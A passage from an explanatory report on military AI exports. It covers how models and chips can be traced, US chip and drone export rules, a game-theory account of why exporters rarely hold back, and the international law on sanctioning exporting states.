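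| Layer | What can identify it | What can break the trail |
|---|---|---|
| Computing modules | Serial numbers and distributors' records | Resale and counterfeit markings |
| Sensors | Batch numbers and manufacturing dates | One batch may go to hundreds of buyers |
| Training data | Distinctive images and labels | The data normally stay behind when the weapon leaves |
| Model | A match with the developer's copy | Retraining, encryption and unrecorded copying |
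| Integration software | Unusual code, comments and file names | Many developers use the same open-source code |
| Updates and cloud services | The supplier's logs | The weapon may work without a connection |
| Finished weapon | Its design, serial number and contract | Copied designs and missing records |

Investigators who recover a model can compare it with a suspected original. The simplest way is to calculate a *hash*, a short code derived from a file's contents, for each file. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. If they differ, the models may still be related, because changing a single number in a model produces a different hash. Investigators can then compare the models' numerical values. A model retrained on new images often remains close enough to the original for an expert to recognise the relationship.

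Both comparisons need the original model, and a foreign developer may refuse to hand it over. Suppose B's firm helps and finds that the model in a wreck from state E is its own. The match still would not show whether C, D or a thief made the copy. The firm could have prepared for this by giving each customer a slightly different version, although retraining might erase the differences. If the model began as one that anyone could download, there might be no customer to find.

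Training data are even harder to trace, because a weapon carries the finished model and its wreck rarely contains the thousands of labelled images used to train it. The best evidence of a transfer is usually the exporter's own computer records of who opened or sent a file. Luck can also matter a great deal. If the Molniya's makers had encrypted the module, the experts might have learned only what hardware it contained.

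An army can ask for better records when it buys a system. In the SIPRI report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and they recommend that governments publish their expectations on matters such as traceability, documentation and testing. D could use such a contract to require C to disclose the model's origin and log every update. Investigators would then have records to request, which matters because the Arms Trade Treaty does not require B to record the model's export. But the contract would mostly serve D, which would have no duty to show the documents to anyone else.

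### Certificates and inspections

Exporters can also try to keep track of an item from the start. One inexpensive tool is the *end-user certificate*, a document in which the buyer names the final user and usually promises not to pass the item on without the exporter's consent. Officials can catch forgeries by checking with the buyer's government that the signature is genuine, but this doesn't ensure that the buyer will keep the promise.

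In 2012, Swiss-made hand grenades turned up in Syria. Switzerland had sold them to the United Arab Emirates nearly a decade earlier, and the Emirates had given some to Jordan. Swiss officials then tightened the wording of their certificates and began to demand the right to inspect exported arms in the buyer's country. In such a *post-shipment inspection*, inspectors check the weapons in the buyer's stores against the serial numbers on the licence.

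Inspections are expensive because they need trained staff who can travel and get into military bases. Even the United States has struggled to keep up with them in wartime. In January 2024, the US Defense Department's Inspector General reported on sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, including missiles and one-way attack drones. The required inventories by serial number were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of equipment that needed them, or 59%, so the United States lacked up-to-date records for that equipment. The report did not conclude that anyone had diverted the weapons.

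The error rate of inspections is hard to estimate. Officials tend to inspect the sales that worry them, so the failure rate among inspected sales does not represent the trade as a whole. A successful inspection can also mislead, because it shows only where the weapons were on that day.

An inspector in D could count all 500 airframes of C's munitions without discovering that a copy of the model was already in E. A count would also miss an update that let the munitions attack without an operator. To detect that, the inspector would have to examine the installed software, which D's army might regard as one of its most important secrets. A certificate in which D promises not to copy or retrain the model would have some value, because it would give C a written ground for refusing more sales if D broke the promise. But neither the certificate nor the count would reveal a breach.

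### Checks on chips and cloud customers

A server in a known place can help locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply, which carries a signature that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed optional software that uses such delays to estimate where its data-centre chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for exported advanced chips.

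The method can produce false alarms. A congested network slows the reply, so a chip that never moved may seem to be thousands of kilometres away. A fast reply is better evidence, provided nobody has extracted the chip's secret key and put it on another machine. The check also works only if the chip is online, so it suits a data centre that operates for years but not a drone computer that never connects to the internet.

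Cloud customers can be traced through their provider, which keeps the chips and sees who pays for them. The United States began to use this in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip exports to China and Macau. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The importer must vet its own customers and deny access to any that are on US prohibited lists or have ties to foreign militaries. In effect, a Chinese company has to enforce American restrictions against other Chinese companies, and US officials will find it hard to tell whether it does.

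Vetting customers who rent chips can miss one that hides its owner behind another firm, and it can turn away a lawful business whose ownership is merely complicated. Because vetting mainly identifies the customer, the provider may still not know whether that customer is training a shopping assistant or a target-recognition model.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips applies to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies wherever the subsidiary is located. But a company that could not buy the chips could still rent time on chips owned by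 someone else. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is intended to close that route.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing to such companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so operators cannot avoid it by using several sites.

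A data centre that starts to supply such customers above the threshold after receiving the chips needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US parts does not apply. Services that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media do not need a licence.

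Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including the customers' direct and indirect owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports.

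In the rule, BIS also warns that it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign firms and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The effect will depend largely on what BIS regards as tolerating evasion, because it might not be able to distinguish a country with few investigators from one that deliberately ignores the trade.

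Firms can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements contestable. It is too early to know how many prohibited customers the rule will catch or how many lawful ones will lose service.

The rule is of limited use against military AI. BIS argues that large amounts of computing can train models that support weapons development, cyberattacks and intelligence work. But a small model that recognises propane tanks needs far fewer than 760 data-centre chips, and the rule does not cover the Jetson that runs it, so the monitoring would have missed the Molniya. BIS has built its most ambitious monitoring system around data centres, which are the easiest part of the supply chain to see because they are large, connected and in business for years.

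### No general right to inspect

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot send officers into a Malaysian data centre without permission, so it makes companies check one another and threatens to restrict their trade if they don't. Other investigators also need permission or legal authority.

Most tracing after export relies on consent. Conflict Armament Research can examine a wreck only if the forces holding it agree, and manufacturers can choose whether to answer trace requests. An exporting government can attach penalties to refusal. Under a policy that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check on a local buyer for 60 days, BIS starts adding the buyer to a list of firms it could not verify. If the government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS starts moving the buyer to the Entity List. This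 can persuade a government to allow the check, but it does not give inspectors a right to enter.

National authorities have stronger powers at home. US officials can use a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to make a chip company or distributor within US jurisdiction hand over sales records. A reseller in another country may ignore a subpoena unless that country's authorities agree to help or the reseller has assets or business in the United States. A contract can fill part of this gap. C could make inspections and software logs a condition of its sale to D, but the condition would not bind a later owner that had not signed the contract.

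Investigators with a UN mandate can trace items across borders, but only for an embargo that the Security Council has adopted. States have agreed to more in other treaties. International inspectors visit nuclear facilities under safeguards agreements, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member request an inspection on another's territory. No general treaty gives a state a comparable right to inspect another's military AI supply chain, and the Arms Trade Treaty has no inspectors.

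Suppose C's munitions have reached the armed group in E, and E's government invites investigators to examine a wreck. They photograph the module and send its serial number to the maker in A. The maker does not reply, so A's government uses its own law to obtain the records, which show that the module went to a distributor and then to an importer in C. B's firm confirms that the model is its own and that C was its customer. The investigators now know where both main components came from. They ask C for the contract and the end-user certificate, and they ask D how many of the 500 munitions it still has. If C and D decline to answer, the investigators can report that the munitions left authorised control somewhere between C's factory and E, but not whether C sold some directly to the group, D passed them on or thieves stole them.

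## Why governments rarely monitor or restrain military AI exports

C's government had little reason to answer the investigators' questions. It had earned money from the munitions, other states suffered much of the harm, and a frank answer might have driven away customers. *Game theory*, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how two exporting governments can each act sensibly in this way and both end up less safe.

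### A game of two exporters

Suppose C has a rival, state F, which makes a similar munition, and each has to decide whether to sell. In this example, whose numbers are invented, a sale gains the seller 4 in money and influence. Both states also lose 3 each in security, because the weapons may reach an enemy or prompt other countries to arm.

| | F restrains | F sells |
|---|---|---|
| C restrains | C gets 0, F gets 0 | C gets −3, F gets 1 |
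| C sells | C gets 1, F gets −3 | C gets −2, F gets −2 |

If F restrains, C gets 0 by restraining and 1 by selling. If F sells, C gets −3 by restraining and −2 by selling. C is better off by 1 if it sells, whatever F does, and the same is true for F. Both therefore sell and get −2 each, although both would get 0 if they restrained. This *prisoner's dilemma* arises because each seller keeps the whole 4 from its sale but bears only half of the 6 in damage that the sale causes.

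Each state would still gain 1 by breaking a promise not to sell, so a promise alone does not solve the problem. The promise could hold if the two states face the same choice every year and each threatens to sell from then on if it catches the other doing so. A state that is certain to be caught would gain 1 in the year it cheats and then get −2 every year instead of 0, so it would keep the promise if it valued next year's results at least a third as much as this year's. If the chance of catching a sale is only 20%, it would have to value next year's results at least about 71% as much. Better monitoring would therefore help even without sanctions.

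### How large a penalty would have to be

Other states could threaten to punish any seller they catch. This would deter C only if the penalty times the chance of detection exceeded 1, the amount C gains by selling. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must exceed 5. That is more than the 4 C earns from the sale, so taking away all its earnings would not be enough. If the chance is 50%, any penalty above 2 would be enough.

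Punishing C also harms the state that does it. Suppose F would lose 2 in trade by imposing the penalty. By the time F discovers the sale, it has already lost 3 in security, which punishing C will not recover. The penalty makes sense for F only if it prevents later sales. If F expects one more sale, and would lose another 3 from it, F should impose the penalty only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of preventing that sale.

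C can make the same calculation and may decide that F is bluffing. If C thinks there is a 50% chance that F will carry out the threat, the penalty has to exceed 10 rather than 5. A larger penalty would normally hurt F more too, which makes the threat harder to believe. The law may also limit what F can do if C has broken no obligation.

Each state has a reason to leave monitoring to others, because if one pays for investigators and trade data, every state threatened by the exported munitions benefits. A government may also prefer not to look into its own sales, because the Arms Trade Treaty bans a sale if the exporter knows the arms would be used for certain war crimes, and investigating could give it that knowledge.

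The game leaves out a common argument for selling, which is that if one state refuses, another will sell instead. Suppose D wants only 500 munitions and will buy them from whichever state agrees. If C refuses, F sells, and C still loses 3. If C sells, it gets 1. The temptation to sell is now 4 instead of 1, and at 20% detection the penalty would have to exceed 20 to deter C. Restraint is therefore much more attractive to an exporter when no other state can supply the buyer.

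Governments can also replace companies that try to restrict how their AI is used. In early 2026, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to restrict the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI stepped in within hours, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Money and influence

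Türkiye has a lot to lose from restraining its arms exports. The Jerusalem Post's *Turkish defense exports triple to $10 billion fueled by drone sales* reports that the country once relied heavily on foreign arms makers and now supplies nearly 40 countries. Its best-known drone company, Baykar, says in Anadolu Agency's *Baykar* (August 2026) that it exported $2.2 billion worth of goods in 2025 and earned more than 90% of its revenue abroad. The company also says that its chairman and general manager pay more income tax than anyone else in the country.

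Smaller firms are also starting to export drones. Yıldırım reported in *Türk şirketten 30'dan fazla ülkeye dron ihracatı başarısı* (November 2026) that the Turkish firm Skydagger had sold one-way attack drones to more than 30 countries. The company was exhibiting at an arms fair in Mali organised by the Malian defence ministry and another Turkish company. One of its models carries a 5-kilogram warhead up to 70 kilometres.

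Israel and the United Arab Emirates also have large arms industries. Nine Middle Eastern companies were among the world's 100 largest arms producers in 2025, with combined arms revenue of $39 billion, according to SIPRI figures in Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s arms revenues hit record $14.5B as growth tops Israel, UAE* (2026). Five Turkish companies earned $14.5 billion of that, though each ranked below the top Israeli and Emirati firms. These totals include sales to the companies' own governments and do not separate out weapons that depend on AI.

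Revenue is probably only part of the reason governments value these exports. Türkiye's defence exports of $10 billion amount to less than 1% of its economy. But when a drone company earns nine-tenths of its revenue abroad, foreign customers pay for most of an industry that its own government can use. Without exports, Türkiye would have to pay much more to keep the same factories and engineers, or do without them.

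A supplier also gains influence over its customers, who need spare parts, training and software updates for years. The February 2026 executive order *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* made it US policy to use arms sales "as a tool of American foreign policy" and to expand American factories. It gave officials 120 days to draw up a catalogue of weapons they would encourage allies to buy. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that the order puts commercial aims above strategic ones.

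The same order creates a group to coordinate checks on how buyers use American weapons, partly to reduce diversion. But it also directs officials to lighten the "onerous" process for getting US permission to pass those weapons to someone else. Quicker approvals would please honest customers, but the process is also one of the points where officials can stop an unwanted transfer.

Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with state security services. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* infers from the close ties between China's civilian AI industry and its armed forces that the government sees AI exports as a source of geopolitical leverage. This is an outside interpretation of Chinese motives, but it is consistent with the caution of governments that have chosen to build their own systems instead of depending on a foreign supplier.

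### Arming friends and keeping out rivals

Exporters do not usually accept that their sales make the world less safe, and one of their best arguments concerns sales to states under attack. In February 2025, the German company Helsing announced that it would build 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. The HX-2 uses AI to find its target again when jamming cuts the operator's link. A European government that fears Russia may believe that such a sale improves its own security. If it values that benefit at 1, it gets 4 + 1 = 5 from the sale and faces no dilemma, although Russia would calculate a different total.

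A second argument is that if one country refuses to sell to an ally, the ally will buy from a rival that asks fewer questions. This can be true, but it is also convenient for officials, because it can justify nearly any sale and nobody can observe what the rival would have done. The United States has relied on this argument for nearly a decade when changing its rules on large drones.

### How the United States loosened its drone rules

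The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary group that limits exports of missiles and drones that could carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The United States and six other countries set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It is strictest about drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports and approve them only on rare occasions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, all members, as buyers of American drones of this class.

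Meanwhile, press and expert reports named China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of the same class of large drones. Neither country belongs to the group, although China agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines. An Emirati official told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that his country did not make or export such drones. American restraint was therefore no longer keeping large drones off the market, and mainly affected who sold them.

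From 2017 the United States asked the other members to relax the guidelines, then acted alone. The policy that replaced the 2015 rules aimed to avoid "ceding export opportunities to competitors" and to strengthen partners, according to a U.S. government fact sheet. In 2020, the Trump administration began treating large drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted class, and the Biden administration kept that policy.

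On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. *US reinterprets arms control pact ease military drone exports* (Reuters, 2025) lists the United Arab Emirates and Eastern European countries among the buyers likely to benefit. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an unnamed American official said the United States would become the leading drone supplier instead of leaving the market to Türkiye and China. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, which are large, remotely piloted armed drones.

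The game fits this history well. A state limited its exports under an agreement, suppliers outside the agreement sold anyway, and the state decided that its restraint was costing it money without improving safety much. But the rule concerns range and payload, and an MQ-9 drone does not need AI to fly or fire. This history is evidence of how exporters behave, but only indirect evidence about military AI.

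Observers disagree about how much harm the change will do. The Congressional Research Service calls the effects on weapons proliferation uncertain. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could justify looser rules for missiles later. Dent and Rumley, at The Washington Institute, welcomed the 2025 change but wanted the government to combine it with updated non-proliferation standards and strong safeguards. Officials still review each sale, and US law requires them to "take into account" whether an arms export would contribute to an arms race or regional instability, but this requirement does not oblige them to refuse a sale that would.

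The US export control agency, BIS, then eased controls on commercial drones, beginning in January 2026 and finishing in August with a rule called *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026). National security controls now start at a flight time of three hours instead of 30 minutes, and BIS removed those controls from the software and technology for drones below the new limit. It kept licence requirements for military buyers in China, Russia and some other countries. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), BIS reasoned that universities and open-source communities around the world already teach the relevant skills, so the old limit burdened American firms without keeping the knowledge from anyone.

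On the same day, the president announced tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones and parts, partly because American manufacturers depend heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries. Importers can pay a lower rate on products from certain allies if they certify that nearly all the critical components and technology come from the United States or those allies, and the Commerce Department must set up a way to check. The United States is thus willing to attempt component-by-component monitoring of a supply chain when the danger is to its own supplies.

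### Promoting AI exports

The US government is also helping companies to sell AI abroad. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies assemble packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. The government may finance the chosen packages, lobby foreign governments on their behalf and speed up their export licensing. In July, the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) announced that the programme had received 78 applications. The Commerce Department selected the first 33 in November, the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026) reported in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*.

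The programme puts pressure on licensing officers, although it does not specifically promote weapons and most of its customers may want AI for hospitals or banks. The Commerce Department contains both the agency that promotes these exports and BIS, which decides whether to license them. An officer who delays a package to ask about military users is now delaying something the department has chosen to support.

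Chip exports also involve large sums. The U.S. Department of Commerce's November press release, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), describes an agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. The government has even approved sales to its main rival, China. Records released by a House committee show that BIS approved exports of more than 879,000 AI chips there between December 2025 and May 2026. All four Chinese companies that the committee highlighted are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military backing, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not prove that China received any of the chips.

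### The cost of angering a supplier

In the game, F lost 2 by punishing C. In practice, the loss could be much larger if C supplied something that F's factories needed. China controls much of the supply of certain critical minerals and the technology to process them. According to SIPRI, China has used export controls on them to respond to American chip controls and tariffs, and to punish Japan for statements about a possible role in a conflict over Taiwan. The controls disrupted civilian and military supply chains. They also showed Chinese officials in far more detail which foreign companies depend on Chinese products, which would help them target further restrictions.

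These disputes matter to a government considering penalties against China for exporting drones, although none of them began with such penalties. China has signalled that it will retaliate if the EU responds to its mineral controls, and it has shown that it can. A European minister who wanted to penalise a Chinese maker of drone parts would have to consider how long Europe's arms factories could run without Chinese minerals.

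The dependence is mutual, since China wants American chips. SIPRI reports that the Trump administration has used its export controls as leverage in trade talks with China. This also weakens the threat of a penalty, because a seller may expect the punishing state to lift it in return for an unrelated concession.

### The 2026 declaration on military AI

Governments had a chance to promise some restraint in February 2026 at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. The summit's declaration, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), is voluntary. It invites states to assess risks, test systems, keep audit trails and make sure people remain responsible for decisions. Under the declaration, states should also share information about their policies "where consistent with national security".

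Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the A Coruña Declaration. The number of endorsing countries later grew to 45, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). They include France, Germany, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that refused.

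Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while adversaries move ahead. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that the United States and Russia opposed two UN resolutions on military AI.

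Military rivalry between the United States and China cannot fully explain why both opted out of the 2026 declaration on military AI. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026) records that both endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, when they were already military rivals, and that the United States endorsed the second in 2024. By 2026, American policy and relations with Europe had changed. Delegates quoted in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026) said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign.

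The declaration is also a poor test of governments' willingness to limit exports, because it contains no commitment on exports. Türkiye could endorse it without giving up any drone sales. The refusals do suggest that a binding limit on sales would be hard to get, since several leading military powers would not accept even voluntary principles about their own conduct. Cooperation in the export control groups has also weakened. Russia vetoes new entries on their lists, and in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

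### When governments have held back

Governments sometimes refuse sales, contrary to the game's prediction that both states will always sell. In some cases it is fairly clear what changed their calculation.

In 2020, Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones with Canadian-made cameras against Armenian forces in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Canada suspended the cameras' export permits that autumn. It cancelled 29 permits in April 2021, after finding that the use of the cameras was inconsistent with assurances Türkiye had given. Public evidence had connected a Canadian product to a particular war, which made further sales politically damaging at home, and losing one camera maker's exports did little harm to Canada's economy.

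The restriction's effect did not last. A Turkish company developed a replacement camera, and in January 2024 Canada agreed to consider new permits after Türkiye approved Sweden's entry into NATO. Canada put Sweden's membership ahead of keeping the restriction. An exporter of one component can delay a buyer, but the buyer may use that time to develop a substitute.

In Israel's case, the pressure came from the United States, which put the spyware company NSO Group on its Entity List in November 2021. Later that month, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Spyware does not always use AI, but the seller faced a similar problem. The United States had already identified and penalised a company that relied on US technology, so detection was no longer in doubt. Israel also had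 other firms to protect from the same penalty.

Protecting secrets is another motive. Kuramitsu notes that the United States had not sold or given large drones to Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology. The new policy favoured the Saudi order even though Ukraine was under attack and Saudi Arabia was not. The deciding factor seems to have been the risk that an adversary would recover a downed drone. France similarly protected its technology when it sold Rafale fighters to India but refused to hand over the source code. Secrecy can also hinder monitoring, since a company that will not show its code to a customer is unlikely to show it to an inspector from another state.

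A government at war may also ask its companies to withhold information they normally sell. During the Iran war, the American satellite company Planet Labs announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding area indefinitely, at the White House's request. Tech Policy Press objects that the world must then follow the war through facts the United States has approved. Selling the images could have endangered US forces, and the company bore the lost sales rather than the government.

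The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips is the most expensive of these cases. American companies will lose business, and no other state forced the government to act. Restraint was worthwhile because the rule's targets include companies from China, whose military the United States fears, and because few other suppliers can match the best American chips. In the game, if the United States puts its lost security at 5 instead of 3, a sale brings it 4 − 5 = −1, so it will choose restraint whatever the other exporter does.

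Politics affected the timing of the Commerce Department's AI chip rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The danger of foreign companies renting American chips had existed for years, and the department had approved chip sales to China only months before.

C's government is in none of these positions. Its munitions contain no secret it fears losing, F can replace C as a supplier, and the armed group in E is not attacking C. If photographs of the wreckage embarrassed ministers at home, or if A threatened to stop selling C its computing modules, C might start to lose more from the sale than it gained.

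## Sanctioning a state that exports destabilising military AI

State A could refuse to sell C any more computing modules as an act of retorsion, even if C's sale to D was lawful. A needs a legal complaint against C only if it wants to break an obligation it owes to C, for example by cutting off trade that a treaty protects. A would then have to show that C had broken a rule, that A was entitled to respond, and that its response stayed within certain limits.

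### Whether the exporter has broken a rule

Lawyers call the rules on these points the law of *state responsibility*. The standard text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as a record of *customary international law*, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to.

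A state commits a wrongful act if its conduct breaches an obligation that binds it at the time. C's licence for the munitions counts as C's conduct because a government office granted it. A smuggler's shipment would count only if the smuggler was acting on the government's instructions or under its control. But the licence breaches nothing unless C had a duty to refuse it, and C has joined neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor Wassenaar. Harm alone does not make an export wrongful, so if an export sets off an arms race without breaching any obligation, other states have no wrongful act to respond to.

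C might still be responsible for helping D. Under Article 16, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and if the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted this rule as customary law in 2007, so it binds C without C's signature. Suppose D fires the munitions at apartment blocks, and C, knowing this, sends 500 more. Attacking civilians would be just as unlawful for C, so the dispute would be about what C's officials knew and wanted. Under the commission's commentary, the helper must also intend to assist the wrongful act, but the article doesn't include that condition. A seller interested only in the money could rely on the commentary. A court might answer that a government intends a result if it supplies weapons knowing the result is almost certain.

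Article 16 covers only help to another state. If C sold munitions directly to the armed group in E, E would instead invoke the rules against intervention and the use of force. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had broken both rules by arming and training rebels in Nicaragua. It held that funding alone broke only the rule against intervention. A shipment of armed drones would count as arming the group and so break both rules. If C sent only a target-recognition model, a court would have to decide whether that was more like arming the group or giving it intelligence.

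### Who may respond

Under Article 42, a state is *injured* if the exporter broke an obligation owed to that state individually, or one owed to a group of states where the breach specially affects that state. If C arms rebels in E, E is injured. C's rival F is not, even if the sale forces it to buy more air defences, because loss alone does not make a state injured in this legal sense.

States owe some obligations, such as the ban on aggression, to the whole international community. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"). When a state breaks one, Article 48 entitles any other state to demand that it stop and that it compensate the victim. For serious breaches of the most fundamental rules, Article 41 also requires states to cooperate through lawful means to end the breach, and not to help maintain the situation it created.

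The law is unsettled on whether an uninjured state may back up its demand with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The commission's 2000 draft would have allowed this. Several influential governments objected, and the final Article 54 refers only to "lawful measures" without settling which measures are lawful.

Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, argues that the commission was correct to leave this right out. A customary rule needs both a general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief among states that they have a legal right or duty to act as they do. Many governments sanction states that have not injured them, but they usually present the sanctions as policy tools and avoid giving a legal justification. It is also often unclear whether a particular sanction broke any obligation. Writers who support the right infer the belief from the practice. Lim and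 Martínez Mitchell argue that current rules do not prohibit a coalition from taking collective countermeasures, even without UN approval.

Governments also disagree. Costa Rica's official position on cyber operations accepts that third states may take countermeasures over *erga omnes* breaches or at the injured state's request. Estonia's president supported a similar right in 2019, and the French defence ministry rejected it a few months later. A careful government would plan on Hofer's view because a court might not accept the wider one. But each new declaration like Costa Rica's slightly weakens her argument by adding the kind of evidence she finds missing.

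### What an injured state may do

Chatham House (2024), a London research institute, describes countermeasures as well established but subject to strict conditions. Suppose C has armed the rebels in E, and E owes C payments under a port agreement. E must first call on C to stop, then announce its countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it may act at once if it would lose its rights by waiting. E may then suspend the payments. The suspension must be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and intended to make C comply. E must resume payment once C complies.

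E may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with C's diplomats. So it cannot send drones to rebels in C, although that would be the closest equivalent to what C did.

The reversibility requirement explains why governments find it easier to justify freezing a state's money than keeping it. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the EU considered confiscating Russian central bank assets to pay for reparations. Hofer notes that confiscation would arguably have breached Russia's state immunity, and that the EU eventually chose a different approach.

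The states with the right to take countermeasures may not be the ones with leverage. E may buy nothing from C and have few obligations to C that it could suspend. A makes the module that C's factory needs, but may have no right to suspend its obligations to C.

### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council can avoid most of these questions. Before imposing sanctions, it has to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and even a lawful export by C could be enough. This makes "threat to the peace" the closest legal equivalent to "destabilising". A sanctions resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. Members' obligations under the resolution override their other treaty obligations. If the Council banned exports to C's arms industry, A could stop them despite any trade agreement.

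The difficulty is getting the resolution, because the permanent members, which hold the veto, include several of the largest arms exporters.

### Security exceptions in trade law

If A and C both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), A has promised not to ban or limit most exports to C. But Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member do what it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action concerns trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. It may also act in wartime or another "emergency in international relations", or to carry out its duties under the UN Charter.

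The United States argues that each government judges for itself whether an exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed with this view since 2019, when a panel examined for itself whether there was an emergency between Russia and Ukraine. Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, argue that the exception for military supplies is the right one for peacetime export controls. They derive from it a "purpose test", under which the government must show that the goods are traded for military use. They warn that because members may withhold security information, a panel might have to accept thin evidence, and a government could use the exception to protect its own industry.

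China filed a complaint against American chip controls in 2022. The United States argued that the chips would help to modernise China's armed forces. China replied that the items were mainly civilian and that the United States wanted to preserve its technological lead. Both could be right, because a chip with mainly civilian uses can also help to modernise an army.

A's modules would easily pass the test because C's munitions factory supplies an army. A ban on importing C's textiles would not pass, so A would have to show an emergency. The US has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls, and it might also have to show an emergency to justify them. A separate WTO agreement on services, which contains similar exceptions, applies when a foreign firm supplies a model or computing power as a service.

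A government that loses a WTO case may face few consequences. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to this empty body and so prevent the ruling from becoming binding.

### Iranian drones for Russia

Russia began firing Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drones at Ukraine in September 2022. The original version flies to coordinates that its operators enter before launch and does not need AI. The case is therefore good evidence of how governments respond to drone exports, but only indirect evidence of how they would respond to AI exports.

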